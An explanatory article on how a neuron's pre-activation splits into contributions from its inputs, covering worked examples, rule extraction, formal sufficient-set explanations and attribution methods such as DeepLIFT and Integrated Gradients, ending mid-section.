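# Decomposing a neuron's activation into contributions from its inputs

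## How a neuron combines its inputs

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function to give an output. Because the total is a sum, it can be split into the constant and a contribution from each input, which is the input times its weight. Researchers use this split to find out which pixels, words or earlier neurons raised the total on a particular occasion, which lowered it, and which weren't needed for the neuron to respond. The split of the total is exact, but how the contributions relate to the output is more contentious, because the output depends on whether the total passes a threshold, and that depends on all the inputs together.

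Much of the vocabulary comes from biology. Keller (2025) explains in an introductory lecture that a nerve cell combines its inputs in the cell body and may fire if the combined input reaches a threshold. Excitatory inputs make the cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory inputs make it less likely. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple artificial counterpart, in the 1950s and 1960s, drawing on earlier work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

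### From inputs to output

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the inputs and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The pre-activation z is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b, the bias, is a constant that does not depend on the inputs. (The shorthand for the weighted sum is w·x.) The activation is f(z), where f is the nonlinearity, and the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. A bias is a threshold with its sign reversed: a weighted sum exceeds 2.8 exactly when the sum plus a bias of −2.8 exceeds zero.

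Input i contributes the product wᵢxᵢ to the pre-activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example without a bias, in which a neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. The contributions are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. The third input supplies about nine tenths of the total, and the second reduces it very slightly.

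An input is excitatory in a given case if its contribution raises the pre-activation, and inhibitory if it lowers it. The contribution is the weight times the input, so its sign depends on both. A weight of −2 on an input of −1 contributes +2, which makes that input excitatory despite its negative weight. This cannot happen with on/off inputs, but the values inside a language model are often negative, so the same connection can be excitatory on one sentence and inhibitory on the next.

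The nonlinearity determines how the pre-activation z becomes the neuron's output. A step unit, such as the perceptron, outputs 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another neuron in Feucht and Bau's example has contributions of −0.666, −1.8 and −0.552. These are still well defined, but they sum to −3.018, so ReLU outputs 0, which doesn't reflect their size.

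JumpReLU adds a separate positive cut-off θ. It outputs z when z exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used it in networks that extract recognisable properties from a language model's activations, where a small positive total is often a false alarm. Lowering a ReLU's bias removes these false alarms but also shrinks every genuine response. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains this geometrically: a ReLU's threshold determines whether the unit fires and is also the zero point from which its output is measured. JumpReLU separates these two roles, so raising θ removes false alarms without shrinking the responses that still exceed it.

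A gated neuron, a type common in recent language models, computes two weighted sums from the same inputs, passes one of them through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results. Each input contributes to both sums, and neither contribution has a fixed effect on the activation. For example, if the nonlinearity is ReLU and the sum passed through it is 3, an input that adds 1 to the other sum adds 3 to the activation. If the sum passed through ReLU is negative, the same input adds nothing.

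### A neuron with four inputs

For example, a neuron might have four inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), with weights 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0 and a bias of −2.8. When the first three inputs are on and the fourth is off, the contributions are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0, which sum to 4.5. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7. The activation would be 1.7 for a ReLU neuron and 1 for a step unit.

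| Inputs on | Sum of contributions | Pre-activation | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2.8 | no |
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.8 | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.3 | no |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.8 | no |
| 1, 2 | 3.5 | 0.7 | yes |
| 1, 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 1.7 | yes |

Switching input 4 on lowers every pre-activation by 2.0, so even the highest falls from 1.7 to −0.3. The neuron therefore fires exactly when input 1 is on, at least one of inputs 2 and 3 is on, and input 4 is off, which is three of the sixteen possible input combinations.

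The contributions alone don't determine this rule, because it also depends on the threshold. If the weights stay the same but the bias changes to −2.3, the neuron fires when at least two of the first three inputs are on and input 4 is off, and it now also fires when all four are on. If the bias is −3.2, the neuron fires only when inputs 1 and 2 are both on and input 4 is off. Input 3 then has no effect on whether the neuron fires, though it still contributes 1.0 whenever it is on. A JumpReLU neuron with the original bias and a cut-off of 0.5 follows the same rule as the ReLU neuron with a bias of −3.2, but with only the first three inputs on, its activation is 1.7 rather than 1.3.

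The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a more everyday example in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*. A perceptron models the decision whether to go to a cheese festival, with a weight of 6 for good weather, 2 for a willing companion and 2 for nearby public transport. With a threshold of 5, the weather alone determines the decision. Lowering the threshold to 3 means that a companion and public transport together are enough, even in bad weather.

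### What can count as an input

The arithmetic is the same whatever the inputs stand for. In the first layer of a network for recognising handwritten digits, they are pixel values, and in later layers they are the activations of earlier neurons. In a language model, one can trace the inputs back to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Feucht and Bau explain that in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, "neuron" often means a whole filter, whose output is a map across the image, while some researchers use the word for one position in the map. Only a single position has a pre-activation in the sense used here.

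Because addition works in any order, one can also group inputs in any way. Inputs 2 and 3 of the four-input neuron could count as one source that contributes 2.5. However, contributions of opposite sign within a group cancel, so the group's total does not show them.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found a neuron in the first hidden layer of a small digit-recognition network that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the network's score for "3". They computed contributions to this score by accumulating gradients on the way from a reference input to the actual image. The neuron could influence the score along 16,384 paths through the two hidden layers above it. The individual paths made large positive and negative contributions that nearly offset one another. Liu and colleagues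 conclude that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths and not of units. This distinction matters when one traces contributions back through several layers, but not for a neuron's direct inputs, because each has only one connection to it.

### The residual stream

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, an input can also be an entire earlier component. The model keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, take this vector as input and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that first stands for the token) and the outputs of all earlier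 layers.

A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, so it splits along the same lines. If the stream is e + o₁ + o₂ + …, with e the embedding and each o the output of one earlier component, then

w·x + b = w·e + w·o₁ + w·o₂ + … + b

and w·o₁ is the contribution of the component that produced o₁. The single entries of the stream would make poor inputs for this purpose. One could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour at all, so no single entry need mean anything.

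In a one-layer transformer, a neuron's input can be split into contributions from individual tokens. The token at the neuron's own position contributes an amount that depends only on the model's weights. A token that an attention head brings in contributes a similar fixed amount for that head, multiplied by the head's attention to that token. The linear split stops at the neuron's nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues could not carry it through the feed-forward layer as they had through attention.

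Before each layer takes its input from the stream, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by a single number, s, that measures their spread, and applying a learned scale and offset. The steps other than the division are fixed, so one can fold them into the neuron's weights and bias, but s depends on the whole stream. If we hold s at its value for the given input, each component contributes (w·o)/s, and the contributions again add up to the exact total.

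But s would change if a component were missing. A component whose contribution is zero can still make the vector larger, and so shrink the other components' contributions. Elhage and colleagues add that contributions that pass through different normalisations are hard to compare.

The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the sum over components, though exact, is of little use, because changing one component alters the input to all the later ones, which respond nonlinearly. Even a network without a residual stream is a sum of its components in this weak sense. This is a good objection to using the split to predict the effect of an intervention, but the split is still valid as a description of a single run of the model in which nothing is changed.

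### Superposition, features and transcoders

A contribution is hard to interpret if the unit it comes from has no clear meaning, which is usually the case in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If that neuron contributes 1.5 to a later neuron, the number is correct, but we can't tell from it which of the four was in the text.

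The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons and spreads each property over several of them. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store extra properties by using directions that are not all at right angles. They trained a network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

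The drawback is interference, meaning that the presence of one property registers as the faint presence of others, but properties rarely interfere with each other if they rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks.

Researchers now often replace raw neurons with features, which are units learned by an auxiliary network that each ideally represent one recognisable property. A sparse autoencoder learns features by reconstructing a model's activations from a few active units at a time. A transcoder learns to imitate a feed-forward layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used a single wide layer of ReLU units and trained it with a penalty on total activation, so that few units are active at once. Each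 feature has an encoder vector, which holds its input weights, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token and with normalisation set aside, is then

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

This is again input times weight. The activation changes from text to text, but the weight is fixed after training, so it describes the connection in general. Autoencoder features have no such fixed weight between them across a feed-forward layer, because the path runs through the original neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and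 38 autoencoder features. Others have since applied transcoders outside language, as in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold the normalisation and the attention patterns fixed, so each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of the contributions that reach it. Their method therefore doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. The sum is also exact only for a substitute network, in which features replace the original model's feed-forward layers. With their largest set of features, the substitute for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They can add correction terms that make the outputs match perfectly on a given prompt, but the two networks may still reach those outputs by different mechanisms.

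### How much, and which together

In the earlier four-input example, inputs 1, 2 and 3 were on. Inputs 2 and 3 contributed 1.5 and 1.0 to the pre-activation, and the neuron would still have fired if either one had been off. With both off, the pre-activation would have been −0.8 and the neuron would not have fired. Input 4 was off and contributed nothing, but the neuron would not have fired if input 4 had been on.

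Evidence about a decomposition therefore has to establish how much each input contributed and which inputs had to be present together. Multiplying each input by its weight gives its contribution to the pre-activation. For the activation, there are several competing rules for dividing a value of 1.7 among inputs that added 4.5 and a bias that subtracted 2.8. The weights and threshold fully determine which inputs must be present together, but the number of combinations to check doubles with each additional input, and a neuron in a large model has thousands of inputs.

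## Finding the sufficient combinations from the weights

The aim is to find the neuron's minimal sufficient sets. A sufficient set is a list of conditions, such as "input 1 on" or "input 4 off", that together guarantee firing. It is minimal if dropping any condition loses the guarantee. A neuron with 40 on/off inputs has about a trillion input combinations, so a practical method has to use the weights to skip most of them.

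The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, with every unmentioned excitatory input off and every unmentioned inhibitory input on. In the four-input neuron, having inputs 1 and 2 on is therefore not sufficient, because input 4 might also be on. Requiring input 4 to be off makes the combination sufficient.

### The SUBSET search

Around 1990, several researchers tried to turn trained networks into if-then rules, one neuron at a time. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call the most direct method SUBSET and credit similar versions to Saito and Nakano and to Fu. The method assumes that every unit's output is close to either 0 or 1, so each connection contributes either its full weight or nothing. Since no output is negative, positive weights can only excite the neuron and negative weights can only inhibit it, so the search can treat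 the two kinds separately.

The first step is to find groups of excitatory inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold. For the four-input neuron, with its threshold of 2.8, the groups are inputs 1 and 2, inputs 1 and 3, and inputs 1, 2 and 3.

The second step is to find, for each of these groups, the smallest groups of inhibitory inputs that could cancel its margin over the threshold. The margins are 0.7, 0.2 and 1.7. Input 4 subtracts 2.0, which cancels any of them, so it has to be off in every case. The last step removes redundant rules: a rule that requires all three excitatory inputs adds nothing to the rules that require only two. Two minimal sufficient sets remain:

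- inputs 1 and 2 on, input 4 off
- inputs 1 and 3 on, input 4 off

Discarding the larger group before the second step can lose a minimal sufficient set. With a bias of −2.3, inputs 1, 2 and 3 together have a margin of 2.2, which input 4 cannot cancel. "All three on" is then a minimal sufficient set, as are the three sets that combine two excitatory inputs with the absence of input 4. Inhibitory inputs can also work jointly. If two inputs with weights of −0.5 each replaced input 4 in the original neuron, neither alone could stop inputs 1 and 2 from firing it, but both together could.

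The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 20 excitatory inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 9.5. Any ten inputs are enough to reach the threshold and no nine are, so each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs is a minimal sufficient set. With ten inputs and a threshold of 4.5, there are only 252. When the number of sets grows this fast, no search can list them all quickly for a neuron with many inputs.

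Practical versions therefore stop the search early. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik report that this method still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. In their own method, they instead capped the number of groups that each step may return. With either limit, the rules can miss some combinations that make the unit fire.

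### Rules that count conditions

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules often repeated a simple pattern. In one of their examples, a unit A has equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. SUBSET returns four rules for A, but a single rule can replace them: A fires if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold.

This is an N-of-M rule, which requires at least N of M listed conditions to hold. It reduces to "and" when N equals M, and to "or" when N is 1. The single rule "10 of these 20 inputs" replaces the 184,756 sets above. The four-input neuron with a bias of −2.3 also follows such a rule, 3 of {1, 2, 3, not 4}, even though its weights are unequal. With the original bias, no single N-of-M rule fits, because input 1 is required while inputs 2 and 3 can substitute for each other.

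Towell and Shavlik's algorithm searches for N-of-M rules directly. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), illustrates it on a unit with seven excitatory inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Four of the weights are near 1 and three, from inputs A, C and F, are near 6. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Group connections with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
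2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 1.1 and 6.1.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires. Two large weights total 12.2 and pass the threshold unaided, while one large weight and all four small ones total only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
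5. Write each unit as a weighted count. Here the unit fires if 6.1 times the number of A, C and F that are on exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify where possible, here to "2 of {A, C, F}".

The last step can produce several rules. Suppose four inputs each contribute 5.1, three others each contribute 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The unit fires if two of the four are on, if one of the four and two of the three are on, or if all three of the weaker inputs are on. These three rules cover 19 minimal sufficient sets. If a unit needs more than five rules, the algorithm leaves it as a weighted count.

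When the arithmetic in step 3 does not eliminate a group, the algorithm silences the group on each training example and removes it if silencing it never causes a misclassification. The rules therefore depend on the training data as well as the weights. Steps 2 to 4 also alter the network, so the rules describe a simplified version of it, and only experiments can establish how closely they match the original.

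### Tests on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks that classify DNA sequences. Instead of starting from random weights, they translated rules from the biological literature into a network with a unit for each term in the rules. They then trained the network on examples and extracted rules from it. The first task was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, in stretches of 57 nucleotides. It had 106 examples, half of them promoters. The second was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. They used 1,000 examples of 60 nucleotides each for this task. Before training, the biologists' rules correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice junction examples.

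On new examples, the N-of-M rules were about as accurate as the networks in both tasks, and SUBSET's rules were significantly worse. On the training examples, Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same answer as the network. The N-of-M rules agreed with the network on 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. SUBSET needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The N-of-M method extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, although five of them were still weighted counts.

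The N-of-M rules agreed with the network much less often when the network was wrong, giving the same answer on only 10% of the promoter examples it misclassified. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction improves accuracy on new examples by removing weak connections that fit chance patterns in the training data. If so, removing those connections also makes the rules a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

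The biological starting point also made the inputs readable. The top promoter rule requires two units called "minus35" and "minus10", which stand for two sites where a protein binds to the DNA. These names are informative only if the units still play the same roles after training. Towell and Shavlik found that they usually did, but wrote in 1991 that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions. In a language model, we could learn almost nothing from a correct rule that requires one polysemantic neuron to be on and another to be off. Features are easier to read, but their activations vary in strength, so they violate the assumption that inputs are nearly binary.

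### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, thought people would find rules with weighted counts hard to reason about, so their method finds the closest purely symbolic rule. Each N-of-M rule has a template, an idealised pattern of equal-sized weights and a bias that would implement it. The method picks the template nearest to the unit's actual weights.

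A unit with k inputs has 2k·3ᵏ⁻¹ possible N-of-M rules, or 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. The weights eliminate nearly all of them. The best candidates for a rule with M conditions are the M inputs with the largest absolute weights, and the sign of each weight determines whether the input should be on or off. This leaves one template for each choice of N and M. The sign of the bias excludes about half of those, leaving 30 for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. These counts apply to inputs coded as −1 and +1. With 0 and 1, the method needs many more templates.

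Recoding the four-input neuron in this way doesn't change when it fires. Its weights become 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and −1.0, its bias becomes −1.55, and the number of templates falls from 216 to 6. The nearest template corresponds to the rule "inputs 1 and 2 on, input 4 off". This rule misses one of the three combinations that make the neuron fire, the one with inputs 1 and 3 on, even though the squared distance from the template to the weight vector is only 6% of the vector's squared length. Two units with similar weights can follow different rules if a combination lies close to the threshold.

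Alexander and Mozer also describe an extended form that adds required or alternative conditions to an N-of-M rule. This form can express the neuron's true rule, that input 1 is on, input 4 is off, and 1 of {2, 3} is on. The number of templates rises to 150 for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty, which is still manageable.

For promoters, the method extracted a single "5 of" rule, which classified 87.6% of new examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network. On two other tasks, the rules were about as accurate as the network. They scored 95.9% to the network's 95.7% when predicting politicians' parties from their votes, and 95.2% to its 95.8% when diagnosing breast tumours.

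### Sufficient sets for a particular case

More recent work, often called formal explanation, requires exact guarantees but usually addresses the narrower question of which input values in a particular case are enough to fix the outcome, whatever values the other inputs take. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) answered this question for linear classifiers in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. These classifiers compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as a step unit does.

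Their method first calculates, for each input, how far the pre-activation would fall if that input moved from its current value to its worst one. For the four-input neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 3 on and input 4 off, the pre-activation is 1.7 and the falls are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0. A group of inputs can vary freely as long as its falls total less than 1.7. Either input 2 or input 3 can vary, but not both, since their falls total 2.5. Inputs 1 and 4 must stay fixed, since each has a fall of 2.0. This gives the same two minimal sufficient sets that SUBSET found.

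The inputs no longer have to be nearly binary. If each has a known range, its worst value is one end of the range, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. An input with a positive weight then meets its condition when it is at least as large as it is now.

To find a smallest sufficient set, one fixes the inputs with the largest falls first and stops as soon as the falls of the remaining inputs total less than the pre-activation. This is optimal because swapping a fixed input for one with a larger fall reduces the total fall of the remaining inputs. Sorting the inputs takes most of the time, so the method is fast even with thousands of them.

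Marques-Silva and colleagues also showed how to list every minimal sufficient set. Their algorithm takes the inputs in order from largest fall to smallest and branches at each one, fixing the input on one branch and leaving it free on the other. A branch ends as soon as the guarantee holds. The last input fixed has the smallest fall of those fixed, and the guarantee did not hold without it. Releasing any other fixed input would cause a fall at least as large, so the set is minimal. The algorithm skips branches where the guarantee cannot hold, so the time between one set and the next grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The algorithm therefore has polynomial delay, though the full list can still be exponentially long.

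Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one term per input, trained on 37 datasets. The cases had 29,207.5 minimal sufficient sets on average, even though the program stopped counting at a million. The program never took more than 12 seconds to list a million sets. With so many sets, presenting one as the reason for an output is largely arbitrary. The researchers instead counted how often each input appeared across the complete list, which gives a better idea of its importance.

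The problem is harder if the guarantee must cover all cases, so that knowing a certain group of inputs always settles the output, whatever values those inputs have. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a group does this is coNP-hard even for one perceptron, meaning that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The check must rule out any combination of the known inputs that brings the total so close to the threshold that the remaining inputs decide the output, and finding such a combination amounts to finding numbers that add up to a given target. In the four-input neuron, no three inputs always settle the output.

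### From one neuron to a whole network

Rules for single units describe a whole network only when chained together, and small errors can then accumulate from layer to layer. Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, also objected that hidden units often do not represent clear logical conditions, so some may have no sensible rule. His alternative, validity interval analysis, tests rules that link a network's inputs directly to its output.

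The method assigns each unit an interval in which its activation must lie. To test the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output exceeds the threshold", the method assumes that the inputs are in range but the output is at or below the threshold. It then narrows the intervals layer by layer, forwards and backwards, using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under linear constraints. A contradiction proves the rule, because it shows that no input in those ranges can break it. If no contradiction appears, the rule may still be true, because the method treats the layers separately and can miss contradictions that depend on several of them.

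Thrun applied it to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, to find which positions would keep the arm from hitting the table. He started from single positions and widened the ranges for as long as the rule could be proved. One rule needed only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions the rules became very narrow, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the space. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and he doubted that accurate and compact rules would exist for every network.

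Complexity theory has since explained why whole networks are much harder to analyze than single neurons. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for a perceptron, checking whether a set is sufficient and finding a smallest sufficient set both take polynomial time. For networks with several layers, checking a set is coNP-complete, and finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Even a program that could check any set instantly might have to check exponentially many. Requiring sufficiency only with high probability does not make the search easier in general. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a minimal set under this weaker requirement is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the strict version takes polynomial time.

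A common compromise is to accept a minimal set that may not be the smallest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a given region. The procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time, leaving each one free if the verifier confirms that the prediction still cannot change. The resulting set depends on the order in which the procedure tries the inputs.

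Two inputs may each be unnecessary when the other is fixed and yet matter jointly, as inputs 2 and 3 do in the four-input neuron, so one cannot test inputs separately and free all those that pass. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by enclosing the network's output between linear bounds. Each input then has a worst-case contribution to the bound, and these contributions add up, so the method can free a group of inputs at once if the group's total is small enough. With only two classes, sorting the contributions gives the best group, much as it does for a single neuron.

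On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, an earlier method, VERIX+, found sufficient sets of 160 pixels on average and took 57 seconds per image. Combining it with FAME reduced these figures to 114 pixels and 34 seconds. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, the combination was six times faster, but its sets were larger, with 333 pixels instead of 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. All these guarantees cover only small changes to the free pixels, at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, so they are much weaker than a guarantee that holds for any values.

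Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, trace the difficulty to the joint effects of inputs. In a purely additive network, which sums separate functions of each input, the number of verifier calls needed to find a smallest sufficient set grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If the network can also include functions of several inputs, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when each function takes no more than a small fixed number of inputs. They give efficient methods for cases where these functions share few inputs, and for a stricter kind of guarantee that can require fixing more inputs.

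### What a single neuron cannot detect

The additive structure that makes a neuron easy to analyse also limits what it can detect. Ameisen and colleagues derive a simple limit of this kind, which they call the parallelogram constraint, while studying how language models add numbers. Suppose a neuron receives information about two operands, x and y, and each contributes its own term to the pre-activation:

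z(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + b

The functions p and q can be anything, so each number can have its own arbitrary contribution. Adding the pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 gives

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2b = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

If the neuron fires for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The neuron therefore also fires for 1+3 or 2+4. Those sums are 4 and 6, so no neuron of this kind can fire exactly when the total is 5. The same argument works for JumpReLU, since two values above the cut-off cannot have the same sum as two values at or below it.

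The four-input neuron also obeys the constraint. With input 1 on and input 4 off, the pre-activation is 0.7 if only input 2 is added and 0.2 if only input 3 is added. It is 1.7 if both are added and −0.8 if neither is, and each pair sums to 0.9. A neuron that fires for each input alone must therefore also fire when both are on or when neither is, so it cannot detect "exactly one of the two". It also cannot detect that two operands are equal, because a neuron that fires for (1, 1) and (2, 2) must also fire for (1, 2) or (2, 1).

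The constraint does allow a neuron to detect that a total is at least 5, or that the operands are one particular pair. A second layer can then combine such neurons. In Alexander and Mozer's rules for a network that recognised "exactly two of six properties", one hidden unit detects "at least two", another detects "at least three", and the output requires the first to be on and the second off. Ameisen and colleagues found a different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for particular pairs, such as final digits of 6 and 9, feed into features for the sum.

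In a transformer, the proof also requires the attention patterns and the normalisation to be the same for all four sums. Both can differ between prompts, in which case the pre-activation may not split into the same two functions for every prompt.

Gated neurons are not bound by this constraint, because they multiply two sums. If one sum is x + y − 4.5, passed through ReLU, and the other is 5.5 − x − y, then for whole numbers the product is positive only when x + y is 5. A single gated neuron can therefore respond positively to only one total, which an ordinary neuron cannot do, but trained models may not use it that way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined the gated neurons that perform addition in the language model Llama and found that the calculation was spread over many of them. Neurons whose responses repeated at the same interval, such as every 5 or every 10, jointly determined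 the sum within that interval.

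## Dividing the activation among the inputs

An input's contribution to the pre-activation does not depend on the other inputs, but its effect on the activation does. In the four-input neuron, switching on input 3 adds nothing to the activation if inputs 1 and 2 are off, 0.2 if only input 1 is on, and 1.0 if both are on. Saying how much input 3 contributed to the activation therefore requires a rule for choosing among these figures or combining them, and researchers have proposed several.

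The ReLU version of that neuron has an activation of 1.7 when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on and input 4 is off. Most rules for dividing the activation among the inputs also need a reference, and a natural one is all four inputs off, where the activation is 0.

### Freezing the nonlinearity

The simplest rule replaces the nonlinearity with a fixed multiplier. If s is the ratio of the activation to the pre-activation in the case at hand, then

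f(z) = s·w₁x₁ + s·w₂x₂ + … + s·wₙxₙ + s·b

and input i contributes s·wᵢxᵢ to the activation. For a ReLU neuron that fires, s is 1, so the contributions are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the bias keeps −2.8. If the neuron does not fire, s is 0 and so is every contribution.

For ReLU, s is also the slope of the nonlinearity, so this rule is the same as "gradient times input", which multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. The two rules differ for smooth nonlinearities such as SiLU, which is common in recent language models and multiplies z by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds σ(z) fixed at its current value. At a pre-activation of 1.7, σ(z) is 0.846 and the activation is 1.437. The contributions, including the bias, add up to exactly the activation. The slope of SiLU at the same point is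 1.068, so gradient times input would give a total of 1.815.

Freezing also works through many layers. In *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019) delete the ReLU neurons that are not firing on a given input, which leaves a chain of linear steps. Multiplying the weights of these steps together gives any later neuron's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a bias.

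Suppose the four-input neuron feeds a later neuron with weight 0.5 and bias 0.2, and none of the later neuron's other inputs are firing. The later neuron's pre-activation is 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.05. In terms of the original inputs, its weights are 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and −1.0, and its bias is 0.5 × (−2.8) + 0.2 = −1.2. These are "switched" weights because they change whenever a neuron on the path from the inputs starts or stops firing.

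The frozen rule often assigns a large share of the activation to the bias. To spread that share over the inputs, Szymanski and colleagues find the neuron's "centre" c, the point closest to the actual input at which the pre-activation is zero. They credit input i with wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), which equals the pre-activation multiplied by wᵢ² and divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the running example, the four inputs get 0.604, 0.340, 0.151 and 0.604.

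Input 4 gets as much credit as input 1 even though it is off. It is inhibitory and has a value of 0.302 at the centre, so turning it fully off raises the pre-activation. It seems right to credit the absence of an inhibitory input, since the neuron could not fire with input 4 on. But the formula gives every input's contribution the same sign, so an inhibitory input that is on also gets positive credit whenever the neuron fires.

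### Measuring from a reference

Frozen contributions can jump when the activation hardly changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU neuron with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, its contribution is 0. When the input is just above 10, it contributes slightly more than 10 and the bias contributes −10, although the activation is still close to 0. The rule can also miss an input's effect altogether. If a network's output levels off once two inputs add up to more than 1, and both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and so are both contributions.

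Their method, DeepLIFT, instead explains how far each activation differs from its value on a reference input. If Δ stands for a difference from the reference, the Rescale rule gives input i a contribution of

wᵢΔxᵢ × (Δactivation / Δpre-activation)

In the running example, the activation rises by 1.7 while the pre-activation rises by 4.5, so the inputs' contributions to the activation are 37.8% of their contributions to the pre-activation, or 0.756, 0.567 and 0.378. The bias contributes nothing because it is the same in both cases. In deeper networks, these ratios are multiplied from layer to layer, as with ordinary gradients, so a single backward pass is enough.

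Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves the inputs in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. For a network F, input i contributes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

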